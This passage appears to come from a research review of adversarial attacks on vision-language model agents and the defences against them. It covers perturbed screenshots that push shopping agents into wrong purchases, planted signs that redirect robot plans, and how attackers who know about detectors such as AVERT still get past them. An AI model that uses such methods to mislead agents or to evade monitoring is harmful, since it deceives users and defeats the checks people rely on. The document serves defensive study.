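GTM, a defence presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, suppresses some of the visual tokens inside the model. It chooses them using gradients, which measure how much a small change in a token would change the model's output and so can show which parts of the picture most influence the answer. GTM should work well against attacks that rely on a few unusually influential tokens, such as those from one perturbed thumbnail.

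Suppressing tokens is riskier on a screenshot than on a photograph. In the typical design described earlier, each token stands for a square of about 28 by 28 pixels. In a photograph, that square might be a bit of sky that looks like the squares around it. On a shopping page with ordinary small type, it can hold about four characters, which is enough for "$499". Neighbouring tokens carry some information about the missing square, but that may not include the exact digits.

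Gradients don't fully solve this problem, because a legitimate part of the screen can also strongly influence the answer. If the user asks for the cheapest item, the price should be among the most influential things on the page.

### Checking the proposed action

A developer can check what the agent proposes to do instead of protecting its view of the page. In one version, which Qian and Kang call "Verify-then-Act", a separate module checks the conditions that matter before the agent can act, for example by reading the prices with text-recognition software and comparing them. The module doesn't rely on the VLM's assessment of the product, so a picture that makes an expensive coffee machine seem cheap to the VLM shouldn't affect the check.

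PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82% to 12% with this check, and to 9% with Robust-CLIP added. This was the largest reduction of any defence in the study. Accuracy without an attack also fell the most, from 96% to 88% with the check alone and to 87% with both. The paper describes the check only in outline and doesn't report how many of the additional failures were wrong purchases and how many were correct purchases that the check blocked.

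Whether the check is worth running depends on how common attacks are. It prevents 70 wrong purchases in every 100 attacks but loses 8 correct results in every 100 ordinary tasks. If both errors mattered equally, about one task in ten would have to be an attack before the check did more good than harm. At the earlier assumption of one attack in 10,000 tasks, a wrong purchase would have to be more than 1,000 times as harmful as a lost correct result. A developer could lose fewer correct results by running the check only before payments above a certain amount, or by asking the user when it fails.

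The check also needs a condition that a program can test. In a supplementary experiment, PriceBlind succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user set a strict limit of $50 and about 95% when the user asked for "the best deal ASAP". The attack therefore succeeded more often when the request gave a verifier less to check. Qian and Kang also warn that attackers could target the text-recognition software. A merchant might not even need a perturbation if a false price printed in the product photograph could mislead the software.

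Another option is to give the agent the page's code, which contains the prices as text. In a preliminary comparison, PriceBlind succeeded in 82% of cases with screenshots alone, 52% with screenshots and code, and 13% with code alone. An agent given only code can't respond to the perturbation in the image, so the 13% presumably reflects ordinary mistakes or some other effect of the set-up. Reading the code would also expose the agent to any instructions an attacker hides there.

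A general check on whether an action fits the user's request helps much less. In the Chameleon study, a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each proposed action with the user's instruction and stopped any that looked inconsistent or risky. On simulated pages of a music-streaming site, this lowered Chameleon's success rate against the OS-Atlas agent only from 43.75% to 36.42%. Elsewhere in the study, a defensive system prompt lowered one success rate only from 60.75% to 60.21%.

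The second model let through a surprising number of these actions, given that the user hadn't asked to visit the attacker's site. Perhaps opening a promotional page seemed a normal part of browsing for music. The check also blocked some harmless actions, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how many. It needs an extra model call at every step. The task of PriceBlind's verifier was much easier because it could compare two numbers.

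### Signs that an agent should obey

Ignoring instructions from anyone but the user has been the best response so far, but a robot or a driving agent can't always do that, because it needs to obey signs such as "Road Closed". Chang and colleagues call an agent's failure to tell which signs should override the user "trust boundary confusion".

The researchers tested seven VLMs as agents that edit pictures or plan household tasks for a robot. The user gave an instruction, and the picture contained short text. Some of the text was helpful, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes or a warning that a microwave was out of use. The rest was misleading, such as an order to crop the picture or throw away the user's credit card. They counted the text as successful if the agent's plan moved closer to the text's instruction than to the user's.

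Their defence divides the work between three calls to the same model:

1. An observation agent lists all the text and symbols in the picture.
2. A judgement agent compares the list with the user's request and with examples of safety rules for that kind of task. It labels the sign helpful or misleading.
3. An execution agent makes the plan. If the sign is helpful, it follows the sign and ignores the user's request. If the sign is misleading, it follows the user and ignores the sign.

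The table gives the percentage of signs that the agents followed. A good agent would score low in the two misleading columns and high in the two helpful ones.

| Model | Misleading, undefended | Misleading, defended | Helpful, undefended | Helpful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 0.7 | 65.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 100.0 |
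| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |

Without the defence, most of these agents erred by ignoring signs. GPT-5 never followed a misleading sign, but it also disregarded 96% of the helpful ones. It would appear perfectly safe on a benchmark that measured only attack success. Most of the models could read such text well when asked to extract it, so they probably read many of the signs but ignored them when planning. Filtering also loses helpful signs. When the researchers removed everything that a classifier flagged as embedded text, GPT-4o followed no misleading signs and no helpful ones.

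Used by itself, the observation step raised the share of misleading signs followed by six of the seven models, including from 5.5% to 36.0% for Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% for Claude. Chang and colleagues nevertheless write that this step moderately suppresses misleading behaviour. Turning a sign into text presumably makes it harder to overlook. Adding text recognition to an agent as a safety measure could therefore make attacks more effective unless something also judges the text.

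The judgement step relies on a sign's wording because a picture rarely shows who put the sign there. An attacker who imitates a copyright notice could probably stop the agent from doing legitimate work, because the execution agent drops the user's request if the judgement agent accepts the forged notice as helpful. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit the system this way with official-sounding wording. The judgement agent also works from examples chosen for each kind of task, so its near-perfect results on copyright notices may not carry over to signs that the examples don't cover.

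### What the guarantee covers

Chang and colleagues claim that their framework is certifiably robust to perturbations of limited size. They base this on randomised smoothing, which in its usual form runs a model on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation shorter than R can change the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, p is the lowest plausible share of copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

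The limit is usually much smaller than the perturbations attackers use. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and 99% agreement give an R of about 0.58. If an attacker changes every colour value in a 448 by 448 pixel tile by 16/255, the perturbation has a length of about 49, more than 80 times the limit. The guarantee also wouldn't help with a written sign, which replaces some pixels completely.

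These numbers are illustrative, because Chang and colleagues leave the formal argument to a supplement. In their measurements, the framework gave limited protection against noise. White-box perturbations on the Qwen agent succeeded 85% to 94% of the time without a defence and 34% to 56% with the framework. Plain JPEG compression cut the success rate of the same attacks to between 3% and 8%. The tested framework probably didn't include the smoothing that the guarantee relies on, because it makes only three model calls, too few for a vote over many noisy copies.

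The researchers argue that JPEG compression also removes helpful signals. In this experiment, though, those signals were perturbations computed to make the agent follow a useful notice. Real notices use visible words, which moderate compression usually leaves readable. An operator could therefore compress the image first and then run the three-step framework, as Chang and colleagues also suggest. Compression would remove much of the noise, leaving the judgement agent to assess the words.

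### The defences compared

The ranges cover the different models or versions in each test, and "points" means percentage points.

| Defence | Attack tested | Attack success, before → after | Cost to ordinary use | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | MissClick, targeted | 45–63% → 4–5% | 1–5 points of accuracy | No |
| Blur | MissClick, targeted | 45–63% → 2–3% | 1–3 points of accuracy | No |
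| JPEG | Chang and colleagues' noise | 85–94% → 3–8% | Not measured | Partly |
| JPEG | PriceBlind | 82% → 72% | 2 points of accuracy | No |
| Blur | PriceBlind | 82% → 68% | 4 points of accuracy | No |
| Random noise on uploads | Chameleon, on RedNote | 26–61% → 1–12% | Visible loss of picture quality | No |
| Training on noisy pictures | Random noise with provocative prompts | 44–60% → 17–42% | From a 4-point loss to a slight gain in usefulness | No |
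| Robust encoders | PriceBlind | 82% → 53–58% | 1–3 points of accuracy | No |
| Second model checks the action | Chameleon, on a music site | 44% → 36% | Some harmless actions blocked, one extra call per step | No |
| Verify-then-Act | PriceBlind | 82% → 12% | 8 points of accuracy | No |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | PriceBlind | 82% → 9% | 9 points of accuracy | No |
| Separate observation and judgement | Misleading signs | 0–12% → 0–3% | Three model calls instead of one | No |
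| Separate observation and judgement | Chang and colleagues' noise | 85–94% → 34–56% | Three model calls instead of one | No |

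## Can an attacker who knows the detector stay both effective and unnoticed?

Almost none of the defences compared above were tested against an attacker who had planned for them. In work on image classifiers, such attackers have usually got past published detectors, often with changes too small for people to see. There is less evidence about VLMs. In the most detailed test, on a defence called AVERT, informed attackers succeeded in about a quarter of cases, compared with less than 1% for attackers who didn't know about it.

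### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors that other researchers had recently proposed for image classifiers. Some were separate neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. Others checked for unusual statistics in the pixels or the classifier's internal layers, and two relied on blurring the image or adding randomness to the classifier.

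Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had. All ten failed when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

Evading a detector sometimes required a larger change to the picture. The table gives results on handwritten digits for five of the ten detectors. The last column is the average length of the perturbation, which was 2.05 when there was no detector to evade.

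| Detector | Uninformed attacks stopped | Perturbation length for an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attacked" category | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Comparison with typical internal activity | Most (no figure given) | 3.81 |
| Random changes to the classifier | 75% | 3.68 |
| Blur | 80% | No increase |

Carlini and Wagner judged that people would begin to notice the changes when the perturbation reached a length of about 3.7 or 3.8. So two of these detectors forced the attacker to choose between evading the detector and escaping a person's notice, but only on digits. On CIFAR-10's photographs, the random changes to the classifier made the attacker use a perturbation about five times as long, but it was still imperceptible. The comparison with typical activity failed completely on these photographs, and in 80% of cases it rated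 the attacked version as more typical than the original.

In 2017, attackers who allowed for blur got past it without giving anything up. That is a reason for caution about the MissClick tests, where blur worked well against attackers who hadn't allowed for it.

The random-changes detector also shows how a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with knowledge of how it worked, it still caught 60% of attacks. After they changed the mathematical goal their attack optimised, 98% of attacks succeeded.

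Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. An attacker who trained a similar classifier on different data fooled the real one 90% of the time, or 98% with perturbations 15% larger. Perturbations seem to transfer less well between VLMs, so secrecy may help more for a commercial model.

### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting tampering in a picture is closely linked to classifying the picture correctly despite the tampering, even though detection might seem easier.

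Suppose a detector is reliable up to a distance ε. It classifies the clean picture correctly, and for every altered version within ε, it either gives the right category or rejects the picture. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists attacks up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a category, use that category.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the category it gives to that one.

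An attacked picture is at most ε/2 from the original, so the search range always includes the original, which the detector accepts. Any other picture in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong category. The search therefore always finds the right category. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

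The resulting classifier would be far too slow to use because it requires an enormous search. But researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by spending more time on each picture, so a strong claim about a detector should be as surprising as the equivalent claim about a classifier. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without additional data, had about 79%.

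Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be much better than the state of the art. The published results for one of the 12, feature squeezing, implied that a classifier could get at least 67% of attacked ImageNet photographs right, when the best existing classifier got 54% right. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the developers overestimated their detectors than that they made a breakthrough without realising it, because most of them had tested only fixed attacks and assumed that the results would hold for other attacks.

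The argument doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. It also assumes that each picture has one correct category, which doesn't fit a VLM's free-form answers very well. Its other assumption is that a distance measures the change to the picture, which doesn't fit patches as researchers usually measure them. Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past existing language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Among the newer image detectors, the response-profile detector's AUC fell to around 80% once attackers optimised against it.

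### How AVERT works

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, describe a defence against perturbations that force a VLM to output text of the attacker's choosing, such as an advertisement, a phishing link or a tool call. AVERT checks how the model's answer depends on the picture and on the question. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. AVERT finds the directions in which the picture's internal values differ most from those of clean pictures.
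3. It tests whether the answer collapses without those directions, or would remain likely if the user had asked something unrelated.
4. If either test raises a flag, the model answers again with those directions removed. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged.

The second step uses the VLM's attention heads, small units in each layer that collect information from the visual tokens. In every head, each token has a value, a vector of 128 numbers in the models tested, and the head takes a weighted average of these values. If an attack pushes every value in the same direction, the push reaches every word of the answer, no matter which tokens the head gives most weight.

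Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this on attacked images for which they had the originals. Removing the shared shift stopped 90% of one type of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped about 8%.

A deployed system doesn't have the original, so AVERT uses averages from 273 clean pictures. For each head, it computes

w = B⁻¹(μ(x) − μ̄)

where μ(x) is the head's average output for the current input and μ̄ is its average for clean pictures. B records how strongly clean pictures use each direction, so multiplying by B⁻¹ gives more weight to directions that they rarely use.

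Some attacks survive the removal of w, so AVERT also looks for other directions u with a high ratio

λ(u) = uᵀC(x)u / uᵀBu

C(x) measures how strongly the current input uses each direction. A high λ means this input uses the direction much more than clean pictures do. AVERT uses λ and w to select 16 directions per head for Qwen2-VL, 32 for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, and 64 for LLaVA, so for LLaVA the repair discards half of the 128 dimensions.

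### The two scores

Removing that much information can also damage legitimate answers, so AVERT does it only when the answer looks suspicious. Let ℓₜ(q) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token t of its answer, given the picture, the question q and the preceding tokens. Let ℓₜ⊥(q) be the same quantity after removing the unusual directions. The likelihood-collapse score is

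s_LC = (1/3) Σₜ [ℓₜ(q) − ℓₜ⊥(q)]

where the sum covers the three tokens whose probability drops most. The score is high if part of the answer depends heavily on the unusual directions.

The question-independence score is

s_QI = (1/12) Σⱼ Σₜ [ℓₜ(q′ⱼ) − ℓₜ(q)]

where the sums cover the first four tokens of the answer and three fixed, unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 plus 25?". A normal answer becomes very unlikely when the question changes, which makes the score strongly negative. If the picture forces the same answer to every question, the score is closer to zero.

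On Qwen2-VL, AVERT flags an answer if s_LC is at least 3.59 or s_QI is at least −1.98. In one example, a perturbation forced the model to output a caption about zebras. The caption's s_LC was 5.91, meaning that the three most affected tokens became about 370 times less likely on average. Its s_QI was −1.79, meaning that the first four tokens were still about a sixth as likely when the question was unrelated. Either score was high enough to flag the answer, and the regenerated answer addressed the user's question.

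These tests flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers on the data used to develop AVERT. As with the other detectors, most flags would be false if attacks were rare. But a false flag only makes the model answer again with less visual information, which does less harm than interrupting the user with an alarm.

### The standard test

Nguyen and colleagues first tested AVERT on attackers who had full access to the VLM but didn't know about the defence. They used four kinds of attack on four open models and compared AVERT with other defences, including diffusion purification and GTM, which masked 5% of the visual tokens. Utility is the share of the undefended model's score that the defended model kept, averaged over thirteen ordinary benchmarks. The ranges cover the four models, and the times are for Qwen2-VL.

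| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility kept | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1–90.1% | 100% | 2.0 seconds |
| Diffusion purification | 0% | 67.5–89.3% | 13.7 seconds |
| GTM | 0.1–1.8% | 80.3–95.4% | 2.4 seconds |
| AVERT | 0.1–0.6% | 96.2–98.5% | 4.3 seconds |

All three defences stopped nearly every attack, so they differ mainly in how much they lower the model's scores. The differences are largest on images containing text. On questions about documents, Qwen2-VL scored 93.3 without a defence, 92.6 with AVERT, 85.0 with GTM and only 14.0 with purification. On web pages, its score fell from 60.7 to 59.7 with AVERT, 36.8 with GTM and 17.8 with purification. Purification as tested here would make an agent that relies on screenshots nearly useless, and GTM would also seriously impair it.

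AVERT was not always the least damaging defence. On a text-reading benchmark, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 86.1 to 76.8, while GTM lowered it only to 82.7.

Removing the attacker's text also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For two of the four kinds of attack, a language model judged whether the defended VLM had properly answered the user's question. Averaged over the four models, the share of proper answers was 64.1% with AVERT, 63.2% with GTM and 75.8% with purification. Many of the failures came on questions about objects that weren't in the picture. For example, when a user asked for the breed of the dog in a photograph of a baseball player, the model with AVERT answered that it was a Dachshund.

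### An attacker who knows about AVERT

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of AVERT. They tested only Qwen2-VL, with perturbations of up to 16/255. They designed a "removal-aware" attack to make the attacker's text survive the repair, and a "gate-aware" attack to do the same while also keeping both scores below the thresholds.

They tried each attack in two settings. In one, they computed 12 pictures meant to work for many questions and tested each picture on 40 new questions. In the other, they computed a separate picture for each of 48 questions the attacker knew in advance.

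| Attack and setting | Success without AVERT | Success with AVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Removal-aware, many questions | 84.4% | 25.8% |
| Removal-aware, known question | 75.0% (36 of 48) | 22.9% (11 of 48) |
| Gate-aware, many questions | 0% | 0% |
| Gate-aware, known question | 16.7% (8 of 48) | 14.6% (7 of 48) |

The removal-aware attack still worked about a quarter of the time. Nguyen and colleagues write that AVERT retains most of its protection, and it did reduce the number of successful attacks by about 69%. But on the same model, it reduced them by over 99% when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

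They interpret the gate-aware results as evidence of a trade-off between effectiveness and avoiding detection. In their view, the attacker's text itself produces the signals that AVERT measures, so an attack that hides them well enough to avoid being flagged rarely works.

The figures support only the second half of this claim. Hiding made this attack much weaker, cutting its success rate without AVERT from 75.0% to 16.7%. But eight attacks worked without AVERT and seven worked with it, so AVERT stopped almost none of the attacks that were strong enough to work. The success rate was low because most attacks failed even without AVERT.

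Eight successes are too few to estimate reliably how many such attacks AVERT would stop. If it stopped one in three on average, it would still stop at most one of eight about 20% of the time. We can learn even less about AVERT from the zeros for many questions, because there were no working attacks for it to stop. Those zeros also come from just 12 pictures. If one picture in five could work, a sample of 12 would include none that did about 7% of the time.

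### Is the trade-off inherent?

There is some reason to expect a trade-off between being effective and staying unnoticed when one picture has to work for many questions. The attacker's text must be likely across those questions, which is close to what the question-independence score measures. But users mostly ask questions related to the picture, so the text doesn't need to be likely when someone asks for 17 plus 25. An attacker who can predict the exact question has an even easier task, and all the gate-aware successes came in that setting.

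The case for an inherent trade-off is weaker for likelihood collapse. Removal-aware attacks can produce pictures for which the attacker's text survives the removal of the unusual directions, so the text can't depend on those directions very much. An informed attacker therefore seems able to avoid at least some of the dependence on unusual directions found in earlier attacks.

The gate-aware attack was also probably far from the best possible. It beat AVERT on 7 of the 48 questions, compared with 11 for the removal-aware attack. A fully informed attacker should do at least as well as a less informed one, because they can ignore what the other doesn't know. The gate-aware attack's goal was stricter than necessary, because it required the text both to avoid the flag and to survive the repair, when either would have been enough to reach the user.

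This resembles Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the random-changes detector, which made the detector look much stronger than it was. They discovered its weakness only after changing the attack's goal. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparable second attempt, and they tested only one model and one perturbation budget. A larger budget might make it easier for an attack to both work and evade detection, as it did for the layer-inconsistency detector.

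The 23% to 26% success rates are therefore best read as a minimum for an informed attacker. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can make the text survive the repair, and they call this the main problem for future work.

People might notice these pictures whether or not the detector flags them. Nguyen and colleagues describe similar perturbations as hard to see at 16/255, but most participants in the bird study, who were looking for perturbations, noticed them at 8/255.

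### Answers that don't look suspicious

Most users will be suspicious if their photograph shows a street and the caption describes zebras. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that avoid this problem. The VLM still answers the user's question about the picture, but with a slant or an addition that the attacker chose.

In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the drop could affect investors' confidence. The model warns of a general loss of confidence when the chart is clean, but calls the drop an opportunity to buy at a lower price when the chart has been perturbed to produce a positive slant. The second answer is coherent and relates to the chart, so a user has little reason to doubt it.

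The researchers tested attacks with twelve different aims on three older VLMs, using 15 pictures. An attack meant to make answers positive raised the share of positive answers from 18% to 44% on MiniGPT-4, from 13% to 41% on LLaVA and from 11% to 43% on InstructBLIP. An attack meant to insert a web address succeeded in 22% to 31% of cases. Some attacks failed, and one meant to make InstructBLIP's answers more negative made them less negative. A language model rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture.

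Zhang and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that the pictures also look natural. They used a budget of 32/255, four times the level at which most people noticed the changes in the bird study, and the SSIM was only about 0.35 to 0.37. They point out that ordinary edits, such as flipping or distorting a picture, give similar scores, but a flip lowers SSIM by moving everything in the picture, without adding visible noise.

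Halving the perturbation budget on MiniGPT-4 reduced the share of positive answers from 44% to 26%. So making the perturbation harder to see weakened the attack, even with no detector present.

They also tested defences that alter the picture. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that were positive, which was 18% for clean pictures. The last column is for another version of the attack, which puts the perturbation in a visible patch.

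| Defence | Perturbation over the whole picture | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 52% |
| Random noise | 66% | 55% |
| Diffusion purification | 23% | 25% |

JPEG compression removed most of the ordinary attack's effect and almost none of the patch's. An attacker could therefore get past compression by using a visible patch. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an attack could survive compression and stay hard to see. They also write that random noise blocks the ordinary attack, but their figures show more positive answers with noise than without it.

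Detection gave mixed results. The researchers compared each picture's vector with the vectors of slightly altered copies, much as other consistency checks do. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.86 for clean pictures and 0.61 for attacked ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores overlapped so much that the check would probably be of little use.

Even when the model's answer reads naturally, a detector that examines the picture or the model's internal activity can still find the perturbation. In its standard test, AVERT cut the success rate of self-interpreting attacks from 87–99% to less than 1%. But those attacks inserted an advertisement or a web address, which contain a few specific tokens that the collapse score can detect. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a political or emotional slant, which may be spread over the whole answer. A check of the answer alone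 would also have trouble with a slant, because an optimistic view of a share price, for example, isn't evidence of an attack.

### Pictures without noise

An attacker can also redraw the picture instead of adding noise to it. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) used a diffusion model to make a picture more appealing to an agent choosing between several, such as pictures of products in an online shop. The attack moves the picture's CLIP vector towards a description such as "luxury" or "premium quality", while trying to preserve the picture's overall appearance. It doesn't need the weights of the agent's model.

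The researchers report a 100% success rate on three open VLMs, but their definition of success is generous. The agent chose one of four pictures, so random choice would select the altered one a quarter of the time on average. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the altered picture in more than a quarter of 100 trials. The researchers also started from pictures they had deliberately made unattractive, so an attack could succeed by turning a bad picture into an ordinary one. They report that success remained high when they raised the threshold.

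Kang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible to people, but they didn't show the pictures to human viewers. They also didn't test a detector. The only defence they tried was adding random noise, which had no effect on the success rate.

TRAP is therefore weak evidence that an attack can evade detectors in practice, but it does show where detectors that look for noise are likely to struggle. A redrawn picture may not contain unusual noise that a detector could measure or a fragile pattern that blurring would destroy. Diffusion purification might not help much either, because the picture comes from a diffusion model and should already resemble the images another one would produce. Tramèr's result offers little guidance here, because TRAP sets no fixed limit on how far the pixels can change.

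A detector that looked for traces of AI editing instead would flag a lot of legitimate pictures, since many honest sellers presumably use AI to improve their product photographs. It would also be hard to say which of the flagged pictures were attacks, because most advertising tries to make products look more luxurious.
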